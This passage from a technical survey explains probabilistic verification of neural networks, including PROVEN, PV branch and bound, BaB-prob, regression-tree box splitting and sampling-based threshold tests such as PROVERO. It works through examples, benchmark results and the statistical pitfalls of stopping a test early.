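PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, uses a single linear bound for the whole norm ball. For a classifier, let the safety margin g(x) be the score of the original class minus the score of one rival class, so that a violation is a margin of zero or less. Worst-case verifiers such as Fast-Lin and CROWN already compute a linear function that never exceeds the margin inside the ball of radius ε around the original input x₀:

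g(x) ≥ a·x + b

Here a is a list of weights, one for each input, and b is a constant. At the unperturbed input x₀, the function's value is μ = a·x₀ + b. If δᵢ is the perturbation of input i, the function equals μ + a₁δ₁ + … + aₙδₙ, and a violation can occur only if the sum a₁δ₁ + … + aₙδₙ is −μ or lower.

In the worst case, each δᵢ is whichever of −ε and ε makes the sum smaller. The sum is then −ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A worst-case certificate therefore needs μ ≥ ε‖a‖₁, or μ > ε‖a‖₁ if a tie counts as a violation.

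PROVEN instead assumes that the perturbations are random, independent of each other, zero on average and confined to [−ε, ε]. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(violation) ≤ e^(−sμ) · E[e^(−s(a₁δ₁ + … + aₙδₙ))]

Independence turns the expectation of this exponential into a product of n separate expectations, one for each input. A lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits each factor to at most e^(s²aᵢ²ε²/2), because aᵢδᵢ has mean zero and lies within ±|aᵢ|ε. Multiplying the factors gives

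P(violation) ≤ exp(−sμ + s²ε²‖a‖₂²/2)

where ‖a‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. If μ is positive, the right-hand side is smallest at s = μ/(ε²‖a‖₂²), and the result is Hoeffding's inequality for this sum:

P(violation) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²))

The paper also assumes that the noise is symmetric around zero, but the derivation needs only a mean of zero.

For a tolerance of 0.01%, this formula requires μ ≥ 4.29 ε‖a‖₂. If all 784 pixels of a small image have equal weight, ‖a‖₁ is 28 times ‖a‖₂, and Hoeffding's condition requires less than a sixth of the margin that the worst-case condition requires. The advantage disappears if a few inputs carry most of the weight. With equal weights, Hoeffding's condition is easier to meet only when there are at least 19 inputs.

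The gain comes from independence, which makes most of the perturbations cancel out. If one coin flip instead set all 784 perturbations, either to their most harmful values or to the opposite ones, each would still have mean zero and stay within ±ε. At μ = 5ε‖a‖₂, the formula would put the violation probability below 0.0004%, but the linear bound would be negative in half of all draws.

The running example has only two inputs, so noise in the inputs has little chance to cancel out. On the ball of radius 0.45 around the centre of the square, the linear bound on the margin 0.3 − y is about 0.322 − 0.222(x₁ + x₂). This gives μ = 0.1, and Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the violation probability by 77.9%, while the true probability under uniform noise is 0.6%.

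### What PROVEN gains in practice

Weng and colleagues measured how much larger the certified radius is at a tolerance of 0.01%, averaged over ten test images. Their networks classify either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The older linear bounds come from Fast-Lin, and the adaptive ones from CROWN, which chooses a lower line for each ReLU node separately.

| Network | Gain with older bounds | Gain with adaptive bounds |
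|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 nodes | 23.0% | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 8.2% | 47.1% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 2.1% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 1.6% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 1.6% | 10.6% |

In the version published in 2019, Weng and colleagues report radii up to about 1.8 times those from CROWN and 3.5 times those from CNN-Cert, a verifier for convolutional networks.

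These gains are much smaller than the factor of six in the equal-weights calculation, partly because a larger ball needs a new, looser linear bound. For the two-layer MNIST network with adaptive bounds, the certified radius is 0.0556 at a tolerance of 0.01%. Accepting a violation probability of up to 95% extends it only to 0.0582. At that radius μ is close to zero, so the linear bound barely certifies the unperturbed image. The bound's looseness, which grows with depth, limits the radius much more than the choice of tolerance does.

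PROVEN's guarantee covers one rival class at a time, so a ten-class problem requires adding the failure probabilities of nine rivals, which raises 0.01% to 0.09%. The paper's description of the experiments gives the worst-case radius as the range of the noise, but the worst-case certificate would already cover all noise within that radius. The theorem uses the larger radius that PROVEN certifies, and the reported gains are meaningful only if the experiments did too.

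For Gaussian noise, the linear bound is normally distributed, so Weng and colleagues use that distribution instead of Hoeffding's inequality. This also works for correlated noise if the correlations are known. But the linear bound holds only inside the ball, and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. The paper limits the noise with a three-standard-deviation rule, which keeps a single pixel inside 99.7% of the time. If that rule applies to each pixel separately and the noise is independent, all 784 pixels stay inside only about 12% of the time. A rigorous bound has to add the probability that the noise leaves the ball.

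*SimCert* (2026) adapts PROVEN to check whether a compressed network still behaves like the original. It computes linear bounds on the difference between the two networks' outputs and uses inequalities that account for the variance of the inputs. These can be tighter than Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the inputs' range, but they still assume independent inputs.

### Adding up the probabilities of boxes

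Branch and bound can tighten a loose bound by dividing the input set. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the published version of their 2024 paper, apply it to probabilities. Their algorithm, PV, begins with a single box that contains every possible input, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats four steps:

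1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability under the input distribution.
2. Use bound propagation to limit the network's output on each of them.
3. If every input in a box must be a violation, add the probability of the box to the lower bound. If no input in it can be one, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut each remaining box in two.

Choosing the most probable boxes makes sense because proving that they satisfy or violate the specification would narrow the bounds most. Both bounds are valid after every round, so the user can stop at any time.

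In the running example with uniform inputs, the probability of a box is its area. A box is safe if x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.8 at its upper right corner, and it contains only violations if the sum exceeds 1.8 at its lower left corner. The table shows the result of cutting every undecided box into four equal squares.

| Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
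| 1/2 | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0% | 4.69% |
| 1/16 | 7 | 1.17% | 3.91% |
| 1/32 | 13 | 1.46% | 2.73% |

At side 1/16, three boxes contain only violations, which gives a lower bound of 3/256, or 1.17%. The seven undecided boxes could add at most 7/256, for an upper bound of 3.91%. At side 1/32, the corresponding counts are 15 and 13 out of 1,024, which give bounds of 1.46% and 2.73%. The calculation examines 53 boxes, whereas a uniform grid of the same fineness has 1,024.

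A specification with a tolerance often needs much less precision than this. The requirement P(violation) ≤ 5% is proved once the upper bound reaches 4.69%, at side 1/8. The lower bound of 1.17% at side 1/16 refutes P(violation) ≤ 1%. But splitting can never settle P(violation) ≤ 2%, because the true probability is exactly 2% and the bounds always lie on either side of it. Boetius and colleagues exclude such ties from their proof that PV is complete, along with requirements whose boundary has positive probability. A slightly different threshold avoids both problems.

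Changing the input distribution changes only the weights of the boxes. Suppose that the two inputs are independent and each has density 2x instead of 1, so larger values are more likely. The same ten boxes at side 1/16 now give bounds of 4.21% and 12.8%, and the true violation probability is 6.96%. The network no longer meets a 5% tolerance, but PV would need further cuts to prove that it fails.

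PV accepts any distribution for which a formula gives the probability of a box. This includes independent variables, mixtures and Bayesian networks, which use a graph of conditional probabilities to describe how variables depend on each other. A correlated Gaussian has no such formula, so Boetius and colleagues treat it as a linear transformation of independent Gaussian variables and add this transformation to the network as a new first layer. PV also handles unbounded inputs by splitting their range at zero, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remaining tail is too improbable for the algorithm to select.

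Boetius and colleagues describe the bounds as certain but do not account for floating-point errors when adding up probabilities. They say an extension could do so.

### Verifying demographic parity

Demographic parity, the fairness condition mentioned earlier, shows why PV works with several probabilities at once. As a formula, the condition is

P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ

Each conditional probability is itself a ratio, so the requirement involves four ordinary probabilities:

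- p₁ = P(yes and disadvantaged)
- p₂ = P(disadvantaged)
- p₃ = P(yes and advantaged)
- p₄ = P(advantaged)

The condition then becomes (p₁p₄)/(p₂p₃) − γ ≥ 0. PV runs a separate splitting process for each probability and combines the resulting bounds with interval arithmetic. The ratio is smallest when p₁ and p₄ are at their lower bounds and p₂ and p₃ are at their upper bounds.

Suppose that the two groups are equally large, so p₂ and p₄ cancel out. If PV has shown that p₁ is between 0.17 and 0.20 and p₃ is between 0.20 and 0.24, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.71 to 1, so PV continues to tighten the bounds. Once p₁ is between 0.184 and 0.190 and p₃ is between 0.215 and 0.225, the ratio is at least 0.817, which proves parity at γ = 0.8 without requiring an exact value for any of the four probabilities.

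Boetius and colleagues prefer demographic parity to "dependency fairness", which requires that changing only a person's protected attribute, such as gender or race, never change the decision. A network can satisfy dependency fairness simply by not receiving the attribute as an input, yet it may still treat the groups very differently through other inputs that correlate with it. Checking demographic parity reveals this, but the result depends on how well the input distribution describes the population.

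### PV's measured results

FairSquare, a 2017 verifier by Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues, also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it finds the boxes with a much slower logical solver. Its benchmark tests whether three networks satisfy two fairness requirements under three distributions of people. The networks have only two or three inputs and one or two neurons. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, PV solved four more problems than FairSquare. On the problems that both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and a maximum of 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and a maximum of 657.

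SpaceScanner, which Hayes Converse and colleagues published in 2020, divides the input space into polytopes instead of boxes. In its main case study, the task is to compute the probability of each of an ACAS Xu network's five advisories when two of its five inputs are perturbed by up to 5% of their range. PV solved 125 such problems in an average of 21 seconds each, with a median of 6 seconds, while Converse and colleagues reported an average of 33 minutes on faster hardware. The runs used different reference inputs, because neither SpaceScanner's code nor the ACAS Xu training data is public, but this difference is unlikely to explain a speedup of more than 90 times.

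Boetius and colleagues also computed bounds on the violation rate of property φ2 on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. They compared PV with ε-ProVe and with a newer, parallel version of the exact count.

| ACAS Xu network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate (time) | ε-ProVe upper bound (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
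| 4.9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

For networks 4.3 and 5.8, the bound that PV proves with certainty in ten seconds is lower than the bound that ε-ProVe reached with 99.9% confidence in about a minute. However, PV was both tighter and faster on only 13 of the 36 networks compared. It also converges slowly. On network 4.3, its interval was 1.65 percentage points wide after one minute and 0.63 points wide after one hour. A million random samples had estimated the violation rate of a similar network to within about 0.02 points in under a second, so PV takes much longer and is much less precise than sampling, but its bounds are certain.

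The last benchmark, MiniACSIncome, shows how quickly the work of verification grows with the number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues built it from US census data. Its neural networks use one to eight variables, including sex, age, education and working hours, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task is to verify demographic parity between the sexes under a Bayesian network fitted to the data.

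PV solved each problem with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes and exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. The variables are all discrete, so trying every combination is also possible, and this was faster than PV with up to three variables. The number of combinations grows from 38,000 with four variables to 2.4 billion with eight.

The size of the network hardly affected PV's running time on the four-variable problem, where Boetius and colleagues tried single layers of up to 10,000 neurons and stacks of up to ten layers. PV has to trace the boundary between "yes" and "no", which may have been equally simple in all of these networks, since the larger ones did not predict income any better. On a harder task, a larger network could have a much more complicated boundary.

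### Splitting on neurons

Boxes become impractical for images because halving every side of a box once produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes, where d is the number of inputs, and even a small digit image has 784 inputs. Worst-case verifiers often avoid this by splitting on the sign of a neuron's input, which makes its ReLU linear in each half. Wang and Tsiotras (2025) extend this method to probabilities in *BaB-prob*.

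A branch in BaB-prob is a list of sign conditions, such as "neuron 3 is on and neuron 8 is off". Given these conditions, bound propagation computes linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output. Linear functions also bound the inputs of the neurons in the list. The probability that an input belongs to the branch and meets the requirement then lies between the probabilities of two polytopes. BaB-prob adds these bounds over all branches, then picks the branch with the widest gap between its bounds and splits it on another neuron.

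In the running example, a single split lowers the upper bound from 32% to exactly 2%, for the same reason that it let the polytopes of Zhang and colleagues cover every safe input. If we cut boxes instead, the bound approaches 2% but never reaches it. BaB-prob always finishes if it can compute the polytope probabilities exactly, but the number of branches can double with every neuron.

Wang and Tsiotras tested two rules for choosing the next neuron to split. The first goes through the network layer by layer. Because it fixes all uncertain signs in earlier layers first, the linear bounds on the next neuron's input are exact. The second uses a score from worst-case verification to estimate how much a split would improve the output bound. It skips neurons whose own linear bounds are too loose, meaning that the bounds are too likely to leave the sign undecided.

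The experiments tested whether the requirement held with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise added to correctly classified inputs or, for the competition benchmarks, to inputs from the original problems. Each problem had a two-minute time limit. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on some of the benchmarks, including several from VNN-COMP 2025.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer by layer | BaB-prob, by score |
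|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 81.7 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2 | 92.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 |
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0 | 91.7 | 100 | 100 |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 30 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 nodes | 784 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 100 | 86.7 |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 56.7 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |

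PV does best on two of the three benchmarks with five inputs or fewer, and BaB-prob does best on everything larger. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, PV's average times imply that it solved each problem either almost immediately or not at all, so cutting boxes seems to have contributed nothing there. The comparison may understate PV's speed, because PV is designed to process many boxes in parallel but ran with batches of only four or eight, although a larger batch would hardly help with 784 inputs.

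BaB-prob failed on two thirds of the problems for the largest convolutional network in the table, even with the better rule. Wang and Tsiotras left out some competition networks that were too large for the graphics card's memory or had unsupported layer types. The image problems tested only one randomly chosen rival class per image, so success on them does not show that the predicted class outscores all the others.

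### When a proof depends on sampled probabilities

Computing the probability of a polytope under a Gaussian distribution with hundreds of dimensions is slow, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability in their experiments by Monte Carlo, with 100,000 random samples. BaB-prob is sound when the probabilities are exact, but the version that produced these results is only probably sound.

Wang and Tsiotras calculate a confidence for each answer with Bernstein's inequality, which, unlike Hoeffding's, uses the variance of the estimates. The confidence exceeded 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems, and they counted the rest as solved too. The calculation uses estimated probabilities instead of the true ones. It also treats the final check as the only one, whereas BaB-prob checks after every split and stops when the result is favourable. The actual confidence may therefore be somewhat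 lower.

If sampling is acceptable, one could also run the network itself on 100,000 noisy inputs and count the violations. If the true probability of meeting the requirement is near 95%, the resulting estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. This would settle, with 99.99% confidence and for a network of any depth, almost any problem in which the probability differs from 95% by more than about 0.3 points. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to establish the correct answers for their smallest test networks. Splitting on neurons has a clear advantage over sampling only if the polytope probabilities have proven bounds, and the experiments do not show how many problems BaB-prob could solve in that case.

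### Cutting boxes near the boundary

Li and colleagues keep the boxes, whose Gaussian probabilities are easy to compute, and try to choose better places to cut them. PV halves a box at its midpoint, regardless of where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies. In the running example, a cut at x₁ = 0.8 would produce a safe box with 80% of the area, since x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed 1.8 there. Cutting the remaining strip at x₂ = 0.8 would produce another safe box with 16%. These two cuts are enough to prove an upper bound of 4%, lower than the 4.69% that midpoint cuts give with boxes of side 1/8.

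To find such cuts, the method samples points in the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on them. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it samples more and mostly keeps those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree, a model that predicts a number using a series of threshold tests such as "is x₁ above 0.8?". Each leaf of the tree is a box. CROWN tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the undecided boxes go back into the queue. A bad sample can lead to a poor cut but not to a false bound, because the bounds only count boxes that CROWN has proved safe or unsafe.

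The paper calls these boxes probabilistic hulls. If the noise is correlated, the method rotates and stretches them to match the Gaussian distribution, so their probabilities remain easy to compute.

The main comparison is with ProbStar, a 2023 method by Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues that follows sets of inputs through the network and works only with ReLU. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of safety was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points for the regression-tree method and 4.6 to 12.0 for ProbStar. The parallel version of the regression-tree method took 47 to 386 seconds per network, while ProbStar took 145 to 747. These figures are not comparable with the violation rates above, because the paper describes the property as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, whereas φ2 forbids it as the worst.

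The regression-tree method always gave the tighter upper bound on the violation probability, but ProbStar gave the tighter lower bound on eight of the nine networks. A user could run both methods and keep the tighter upper bound and the tighter lower bound. For network 1.6, this would bound the violation probability between 0.28% and 1.53%.

Li and colleagues stop once no undecided box has a probability above 0.001%, so a gap of 7.6 percentage points consists of at least 7,600 small boxes along the boundary. They chose the method's settings by trying 250 combinations on network 1.6, which then had the narrowest bounds of the nine networks. That result may partly reflect the tuning, but the other eight results do not have this problem.

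A basic branch-and-bound method timed out after two hours on all nine networks. Li and colleagues attribute this baseline to Boetius and colleagues, but it always cuts the longest side of a box, while PV's experiments used a rule that estimates which cut will tighten the output bounds most. A branch-and-bound method has valid bounds whenever it stops, but these are missing from the table. A second test is more informative because it includes the baseline's bounds after at most 30 minutes. It used networks with the smooth activation function tanh, which ProbStar cannot handle. The regression-tree method had narrower bounds on all nine networks. On network 3.6, its bounds were 6.8 percentage points apart, compared with 22.6 for the baseline.

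The results are much weaker for the benchmark with nine inputs, a controller that lands a simulated Falcon 9 rocket stage. The requirement concerns how the controller corrects a tilt to the left or right.

| Controller and property | ProbStar: gap between bounds (time) | Regression trees: gap between bounds (time) |
|---|---|---|
| Network 0, right tilt | 71.5 points (141 s) | 65.2 points (34 s) |
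| Network 0, left tilt | 83.2 points (225 s) | 26.5 points (24 s) |
| Network 1, right tilt | 55.4 points (225 s) | 23.1 points (19 s) |
| Network 1, left tilt | 35.7 points (117 s) | 7.9 points (13 s) |

The regression trees do better in every comparison, but with a gap of 65 points between the bounds, we can conclude almost nothing about whether the controller is safe. Both methods ignored boxes or branches with a probability below 0.1%, a hundred times the limit used for ACAS Xu, so longer runs could narrow the gaps. Li and colleagues did not run the basic branch-and-bound method here because they expected it to fail with nine inputs. They acknowledge that their own method also scales exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case, and that its total running time depends largely on CROWN's.

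### Methods that avoid splitting

Semidefinite programming replaces each activation function with linear and quadratic constraints and solves one convex optimization problem over matrices. Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues used it in 2019 to bound output probabilities. The approach is sound but incomplete, and the matrices grow quickly with the size of the network. In Wang and Tsiotras's experiments, it ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and out of time on every ACAS Xu problem. Even on networks with five inputs and two layers of ten neurons, it proved none of the 24 true statements.

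Characteristic functions are Fourier transforms of probability distributions. They are convenient because the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of the variables' characteristic functions. Joshua Pilipovsky and colleagues used them in 2023 to compute the distribution of a network's output layer by layer. Their method assumes that the neurons within a layer are independent, which is generally false because they all receive the same inputs, so the result is an approximation. The computation is also impractical for deep or wide networks.

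All of these methods require a fully specified input distribution. Probability boxes relax this requirement by bounding each input's cumulative distribution from below and above, so they can describe noise whose exact distribution is unknown. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) builds on an earlier method that passes these boxes through ReLU networks and obtains guaranteed but unnecessarily wide probability bounds.

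## Testing a probability threshold with random samples

Random sampling is a black-box method that uses only the network's outputs, so it works equally well with layer types that no verifier supports. The tester draws an input from the stated distribution, runs the network on it and records whether the output violates the requirement. If the trials are independent, each one is like tossing a biased coin that lands on "violation" with an unknown probability p.

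### How many samples an estimate needs

If k of N trials are violations, k/N is the obvious estimate of p. PROVEN applied Hoeffding's inequality to the noise in each input. Applied to the trials instead, the inequality gives

P(|k/N − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

The right-hand side is at most δ when

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.01, N is 26,492, rounded earlier to 26,500. N doesn't depend on the number of inputs or neurons, so a larger network makes each trial slower but doesn't require more trials. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases N only to about 38,000, whereas reducing the error from 1 percentage point to 0.1 at 99% confidence increases it to about 2.65 million.

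Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin of error for every value of p. That margin must be wide enough for values near 50%, where estimates vary most, so it is wider than necessary when violations are rare. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its upper limit is the largest p at which k or fewer violations would still be reasonably likely, and its lower limit is the smallest p at which k or more would be. Suppose 1,000 uniform samples from the running example contain 20 violations. At 95% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, while Hoeffding's inequality shows only that p is below 6.3%.

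*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval is still slightly too wide. N trials have only N + 1 possible success counts, so the interval usually contains the true value more often than its confidence level requires. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) removes this excess by adding one random number to the calculation, which makes the confidence exact.

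### When no sample fails

In the running example, 100 uniform samples all miss the 2% corner with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A tester who declares the network free of violations whenever all 100 samples pass would be wrong in about one run in eight.

RF-ProVe's formula for the number of clean samples in a box also works for a whole input distribution. To certify that p is below a limit p₀ with confidence 1 − δ, the number of clean samples must satisfy

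N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p₀)

At 95% confidence, the number of clean samples required is close to 3/p₀. A limit of 1% requires 299, 0.1% requires 2,995, and one in a billion requires about three billion. The next section covers methods for rare events, which are meant to need fewer samples.

A network passes reliably only if its true violation probability is well below the 0.1% limit. The chance of finding no violations in 2,995 samples is only 22% if the true probability is 0.05%, and 74% if it is 0.01%. The tester can decide in advance to allow one violation, but the test then needs about 4,740 samples.

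Wilks's result, which ε-ProVe uses to label boxes, also bounds numerical outputs. After 2,995 samples, there is 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of new inputs will give a value above the largest observed. The toolbox *SAVER* (2024) similarly fixes the number of samples from the required confidence and probability, runs the network, and returns the largest value of a function that measures how far each output is from meeting the specification.

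*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies Wilks's result to the values of individual neurons. The method records the smallest and largest value each neuron takes on randomly sampled inputs, then uses these in bound propagation in place of proven limits. The sampled ranges are narrower, so the final bounds are tighter, but they hold only for a stated fraction of the perturbed inputs and with a stated confidence.

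Sampling also works for networks with very large outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi and Sasaki, 2025) verifies segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. It uses conformal inference, which ranks the errors found in a calibration sample and uses one near the top as the limit on the error for a new input. On street scenes and medical images, its guarantees were considerably less conservative than those of earlier methods.

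### PROVERO's sequence of tests

Checking a threshold can take far fewer samples than estimating p precisely. If the limit is 10% and 30 of the first 100 samples are violations, the network has clearly failed. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, use this idea in a tool called PROVERO. The user sets a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ, and PROVERO guarantees that:

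- if p ≤ θ, it answers "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if p > θ + η, it answers "No" with probability at least 1 − δ.

If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is allowed, so a "Yes" rules out only values of p above θ + η. In one of the paper's settings, θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, so a "Yes" means that p is at most 0.11%, eleven times the threshold θ.

PROVERO's basic test takes two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, and distinguishes p ≤ θ₁ from p > θ₂. It draws

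N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² · ln(1/δ)

samples and compares the share of violations with a cut-off between the thresholds. A wide gap needs few samples, so PROVERO begins with wide gaps and halves them. Tests below θ can produce an early "Yes", and tests above θ + η can produce an early "No". The last test compares θ with θ + η directly. If there can be at most n tests, each one receives an error probability of δ/n, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ.

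For θ = η = δ = 0.01, the formulas give this sequence:

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Samples | Possible early answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 20 | No |
| 2% | 51% | 46 | No |
| 2% | 26.5% | 109 | No |
| 2% | 14.25% | 278 | No |
| 2% | 8.1% | 769 | No |
| 2% | 5.1% | 2,323 | No |
| 2% | 3.5% | 7,641 | No |
| 1% | 2% | 9,567 | Final test |

The last test returns "Yes" if at most 1.46% of its samples are violations. A network with a true violation probability of 1.4% would therefore pass this "1%" test about 70% of the time.

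The samples total 20,753, the same number that Baluta and colleagues report for one of their networks at these settings. PROVERO skips any test whose gap is no wider than η. When θ ≤ η, as in all of the paper's main experiments, this removes every test that could give an early "Yes", so PROVERO had to run all the remaining tests before it could answer "Yes". Running only the last test, with the whole error probability allotted to it, would have taken about 6,400 samples.

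At θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, the median run again went through the full sequence of tests, taking 83,121 samples, while the last test alone would need about 19,000. The paper reports that PROVERO uses 27 and 687 times fewer samples than the baseline at these two settings, but that baseline takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples, six times as many as suffice by Hoeffding's inequality for the same guarantee. PROVERO's early tests save samples only on networks that fail clearly. In the paper's own example, with θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and a true probability of 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to answer "No" and the baseline needs 55 million.

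### What PROVERO could handle

Sampling can test networks far too large for worst-case verifiers. Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to test 33 digit classifiers with up to about 90,000 hidden units, and five classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tests covered 36,971 combinations of network, image and perturbation size. PROVERO was inconclusive on fewer than 5% of the digit cases and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases. The digit cases took about 30 seconds per image on average.

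On ImageNet, each sample took about 0.003 seconds. The paper reports averages of 645,000 to 664,000 samples per image for three of these networks at θ = η = 0.1%. PROVERO's formulas cap a single query at about 177,000 samples, which would take about nine minutes, so the averages probably combine the four perturbation sizes tested on each image. At that rate, the three billion clean samples needed for a limit of one in a billion would take 104 days.

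ERAN, a leading worst-case verifier at the time, timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the digit classifiers, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images at perturbations above 0.05. ERAN's task was to prove that no violation exists at all, so these results do not make PROVERO the better verifier.

Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation radius at which PROVERO still returns "Yes", and called this radius the adversarial hardness. Its correlation with the smallest perturbation found by two standard attacks averaged about 0.85 across the networks. This suggests that random sampling can rank images by how hard they are to attack, although the comparison used only 25 images per network.

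### Why stopping at a good moment breaks the guarantee

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping as soon as they look good enough raises the chance of wrongly certifying a network. Suppose the true violation probability is 2% and the tester wants to certify, with 95% confidence, that it is below 2%. The Clopper-Pearson limit permits this after 149 samples with no violation, 236 with at most one, or 313 with at most two. Each of these tests, planned in advance and carried out once, wrongly certifies the network just under 5% of the time. A tester who keeps checking can stop at whichever of these points the network passes first, so the overall chance of error is above 5%.

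In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) measured the effect. They want to certify that an update to a language model rarely changes the model's decisions outside the update's intended area. In their simulation, the true rate of such changes was exactly 2%. When they recomputed the Clopper-Pearson limit every five samples, they certified 33% of the updates as acceptable, over six times the nominal 5%.

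The simplest fix is to divide the error probability among the checks, as PROVERO does among its tests. With 100 planned checks and a total error probability of 5%, each check gets 0.05%. Voráček checks only when the number of samples doubles and gives the k-th check a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total. These shares never add up to more than 1, however long the test runs, so the tester doesn't have to choose a maximum number of samples.

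A more efficient fix treats the test as a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that violations are rarer than 2%. A clean sample increases the gambler's money, and a violation reduces it. If the true probability is 2%, the game is fair, and if it is higher, the gambler loses money on average. In either case, by a theorem of Jean Ville, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the gambler's total after every sample and certify the network once the total reaches 20 units.

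If all the money is bet on clean samples, each one multiplies it by 1/0.98 and it reaches 20 after 149 of them, but a single violation loses it all. Usama and Qadir put half the money on there being no violations and spread the rest over nine other rates below 2%. Their test can recover from a violation, but it needs a few more samples. They also tried a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value at once.

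| Method | Fewest samples to certify p below 2% | False certifications when p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One Clopper-Pearson test, planned in advance | 149 | 4.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson test repeated every five samples | 150 | 33% |
| Betting test for a fixed limit | 172 | 3.3% |
| Confidence sequence | 451 | 0.05% |

The confidence sequence takes longer because it supports every possible limit at once, so the tester does not have to choose 2% in advance.

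*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows that any fixed-sample test can become a sequential test that gives the same result at the end. The tester tracks the probability that the planned test will certify the network given the results so far, assuming p equals the 2% limit. After 100 clean samples out of a planned 149, this probability is 0.98⁴⁹, or 37%. A tester who stops there can use a random draw to certify the network with 37% probability. The overall error is still 4.9%, but few users would want a safety decision to depend on a random draw.

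### A single test that can decline to answer

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PROVERO's sequence of tests with one sequential test. "Yes" means p ≤ θ and "No" means p > θ + η, each with an error probability of at most δ. If the evidence supports neither statement within a maximum number of samples, the tool returns "None". This guarantee is stricter than PROVERO's because both "Yes" and "No" count as errors when p is between θ and θ + η.

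In searches for the largest acceptable perturbation radius, PROVERO used 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as Li and colleagues' new test. When they forced their test to give an answer under PROVERO's weaker guarantee, PROVERO used about 2.3 times as many. They also ran their test on simulated trials with known violation probabilities. It gave no wrong answers in 10,000 runs with probabilities outside the range from θ to θ + η, and one wrong answer in 2,000 runs inside it. But close to the threshold, it returned "None" at least 88% of the time.

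A radius search runs the test at up to 22 to 32 radii, each with a 1% error probability, so the confidence in the final radius is only 68% to 78%. Dividing the error probability among the radii restores 99% confidence but takes about 1.5 times as many samples. Finding PROVERO's adversarial hardness involves the same kind of search, so the confidence in that radius is also lower than the 99% confidence of a single query.

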